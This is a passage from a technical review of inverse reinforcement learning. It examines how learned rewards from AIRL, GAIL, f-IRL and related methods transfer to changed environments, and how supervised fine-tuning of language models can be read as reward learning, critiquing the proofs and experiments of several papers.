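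In the AIRL maze experiment, an agent had to reach a goal behind a wall by going around the left side during training and the right side during the test. Only the version with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. The state-action version had learned to reward the old route, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It averaged 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained on the state-action reward did not move the ant forwards. GAIL's policy, reused without retraining, scored −58.8 on the ant and −29.9 in the maze.

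Restricting the reward to states was not enough by itself. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories, scored −43.4 on the disabled ant with a state-only reward and −44.8 without the restriction. Fu and colleagues found that GAN-GCL learned poor rewards even for the original task.

The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks, because even a good policy for running on four legs may well fail on two. The result is evidence that a reward can transfer where a policy does not, but testing GAIL's discriminator as a reward would have required training a new policy on it.

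Ni and colleagues repeated the ant test and got 141.1 with f-IRL and 145.5 with maximum-entropy IRL. Their figures for AIRL and the true reward are identical to those of Fu and colleagues, who used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the small lead over AIRL is weak evidence that either method is better. (Their figure for GAIL, −29.9, is the earlier maze score.) f-IRL, maximum-entropy IRL and AIRL all used an entropy bonus and state-only rewards. With each of them the damaged ant learned to move, and it scored 41% to 46% of what it scored with the true reward.

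A less risky way to reuse a learned reward is to treat it as a potential for another task. Ni and colleagues learned a reward that made an agent spread out evenly over a room, then added its discounted change along each step to the reward for reaching a hard-to-find goal. The agent found the goal more reliably than without the added term. Because this term is potential shaping, errors in the learned reward could have slowed learning but not changed which policy was best.

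Sapora and colleagues tested two milder changes on Hopper, Walker and Ant. In one, the environment replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones, and in the other, the lengths of the body parts and the ranges of the joints differed from those in the demonstrations. In both, policies trained on the IRL++ reward did better than behavioural cloning, and adding the evolved potential improved them further, even though the search for it had used only the original environment.

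### Whether the reinforcement learning algorithm is to blame

Several groups have found that AIRL's rewards transfer poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL causes this, not AIRL's design or the environment.

To rule out the environment as the cause, they propose checking whether P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. If it does, they conclude that a state-only reward is determined up to a constant. They then model P for an unknown environment as a random matrix, with each row drawn uniformly from all probability distributions over the states. For large n, one singular value of P − I is then zero and the others are close to 1,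 so the condition almost always holds.

However, the condition is not sufficient. In the three-state example above, P − I has rank 2, as required, but the reward of state 3 is still undetermined. The proof assumes its conclusion, because it sets up an equation that links the potential to the error in the reward, then solves it as if that error were zero. The conclusion may still hold for random environments, because two actions with independent random transitions would almost always pass the correct test, which uses the differences between actions. But transitions in real environments are constrained, as in a maze, where an agent can move only to neighbouring squares.

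The second part of the argument compares on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's data, with off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which also reuse older data. Zhang and colleagues argue that off-policy updates are noisier because they weight old data by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, and that this noise spoils the recovered reward. This is a poor description of SAC, which normally doesn't use these ratios.

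Their experiments are more persuasive. They ran state-only AIRL with either PPO or SAC, then trained new policies on the learned reward with either algorithm. The tests included three changes to a maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long, with five runs each. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best overall, and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. When AIRL used SAC to learn the reward, the new policies did badly whichever algorithm trained them. This fits the earlier evidence, in which Fu and colleagues succeeded with TRPO, which is on-policy like PPO, and Ni and colleagues failed with SAC.

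The results in *EvIL* seem to contradict this account. Sapora and colleagues learned their rewards with PPO, which is on-policy, and retraining still failed, even in the original environment, so off-policy learning can't have caused the failure. PPO wasn't too weak to train the new policies either, because it did much better on the IRL++ reward.

The two accounts are compatible, however, because they concern different rewards. The learner in *EvIL* was built on GAIL, whose reward becomes constant when the learner matches the expert exactly, so stable training cannot preserve differences in reward. AIRL's objective preserves these differences, but noisy training can distort them. Sapora and colleagues expect AIRL to share GAIL's weakness because it also takes small policy steps. Retraining on AIRL's reward in the original environment, with PPO in both stages, would test this directly.

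### Further training of language models

Developers usually teach a language model to follow instructions by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in example responses. This is behavioural cloning, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state.

Because these transitions are known and deterministic, a learner can compute the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) from the network's outputs, without a simulator, and a squared penalty on that reward has no bias from sampling a single next state. Ambiguity from shaping also does no harm, since adding a token works the same way in every use of the model.

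Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use this setting to argue that SFT learns a reward as well as a policy. They take IQ-Learn's objective with an entropy bonus, no cost penalty and γ = 1. For a response with states s₀ to s_H, the objective is

Σₜ [ Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀).

Maximizing IQ-Learn's objective here is the same as SFT. As in IQ-Learn's offline variant, the state values cancel along the response, and because the final state has a value of zero, the objective reduces to the log-likelihood, here the sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ). For example, suppose a response has two tokens with Q-values of 1.5 and 0.6, and the states before them have values of 2 and 1. The objective is (1.5 − 1) + (0.6 − 0) − 2 = −0.9, and the log-likelihood is (1.5 − 2) + (0.6 − 1) = −0.9.

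SFT has no cost penalty to select a reward within the shaping class, so its implied reward contains no more information than its policy. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy's occupancy measure. But their proof assumes a strongly convex cost penalty and an exact match with the expert, so it does not apply to SFT's reward. Under those assumptions, the final reward is the one with the smallest penalty, whatever the expert did.

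They use log π_SFT(a|s) as the reward, since it differs from the implied reward only by shaping. Log-probabilities are never positive, so longer responses tend to get lower totals, and a policy can gain by stopping early. To correct for this, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a baseline, a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

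A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability stayed at 0.9 gets zero. The baseline subtracts the halfway model's implied reward, which changes the best policy, so it is not a shaping term. The new reward favours responses that SFT was making more likely, so training on it pushes the model further in the same direction.

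Li and colleagues first ran SFT on four pretrained models, using 100,000 examples for each. They then trained each SFT model further on r̂ with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, using the same prompts. This stage used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.00001 and no entropy bonus. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, training on the reward log π_SFT could not have improved the policy, because the SFT policy already maximizes the sum of that reward and the bonus.

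GPT-4o compared the results with the SFT model's responses. The table gives win rates in percent on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where 50 means no improvement.

| Reward | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r̂ at each token | 60.6 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| Total of r̂ at the end of the response | 57.9 | 55.9 | 46.6 | 65.6 |
| log π_SFT at each token, no baseline | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.6 |

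Across three benchmarks, the full method won 55% to 67% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it gained 0.2 to 0.5 points over SFT. Without the baseline, win rates were 40% to 51%, and all four models' MT-Bench scores fell. The reward that the equivalence supports therefore brought no real gain, and the improvement depended on the baseline, which the equivalence does not justify.

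Li and colleagues also prove that if r̂ is within δ of the true reward at every token, an increase of more than 2Hδ in total r̂ guarantees an increase in total true reward for responses of H tokens. For 500 tokens and δ = 0.1, the increase must exceed 100, so the guarantee is weak for long responses. The test is also easier than retraining from scratch, because the policy starts from the SFT model and already behaves much like the demonstrations.

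Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had kept the cost penalty. With the entropy bonus and the chi-squared penalty both active, and up to a rescaling of V, they minimize the expert's average of

−log π(a|s) + λ [ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′) ]².

The expression in brackets is the implied reward, and setting λ to zero gives SFT. Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models for summarization, translation and school mathematics. Compared with SFT, the penalty improved quality slightly and made responses more varied. Also training on the model's own responses increased variety further but hardly improved quality. They point out that much of what IRL teaches a robot is how to return to the demonstrations after a mistake, which a language model can't do because it can't delete a token.

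For the version that included the model's own responses, they ranked complete responses by total implied reward and compared the ranking with standard quality scores.

| Task and quality score | Rank correlation with the penalty | Rank correlation for SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics, accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

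The near-zero correlations for SFT are consistent with the failure of the raw log-probability reward in *Beyond Imitation*. On translation, the correlation rose with λ, which suggests the cost penalty contributed to the correlation. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found that the model's own responses were important for consistent correlations, perhaps because a penalty on the demonstrations alone does little to restrict the rewards of other text. These correlations, like IQ-Learn's 0.99 on Hopper, compare totals, so they are better evidence that the reward can rank finished responses than that it can train a new policy.
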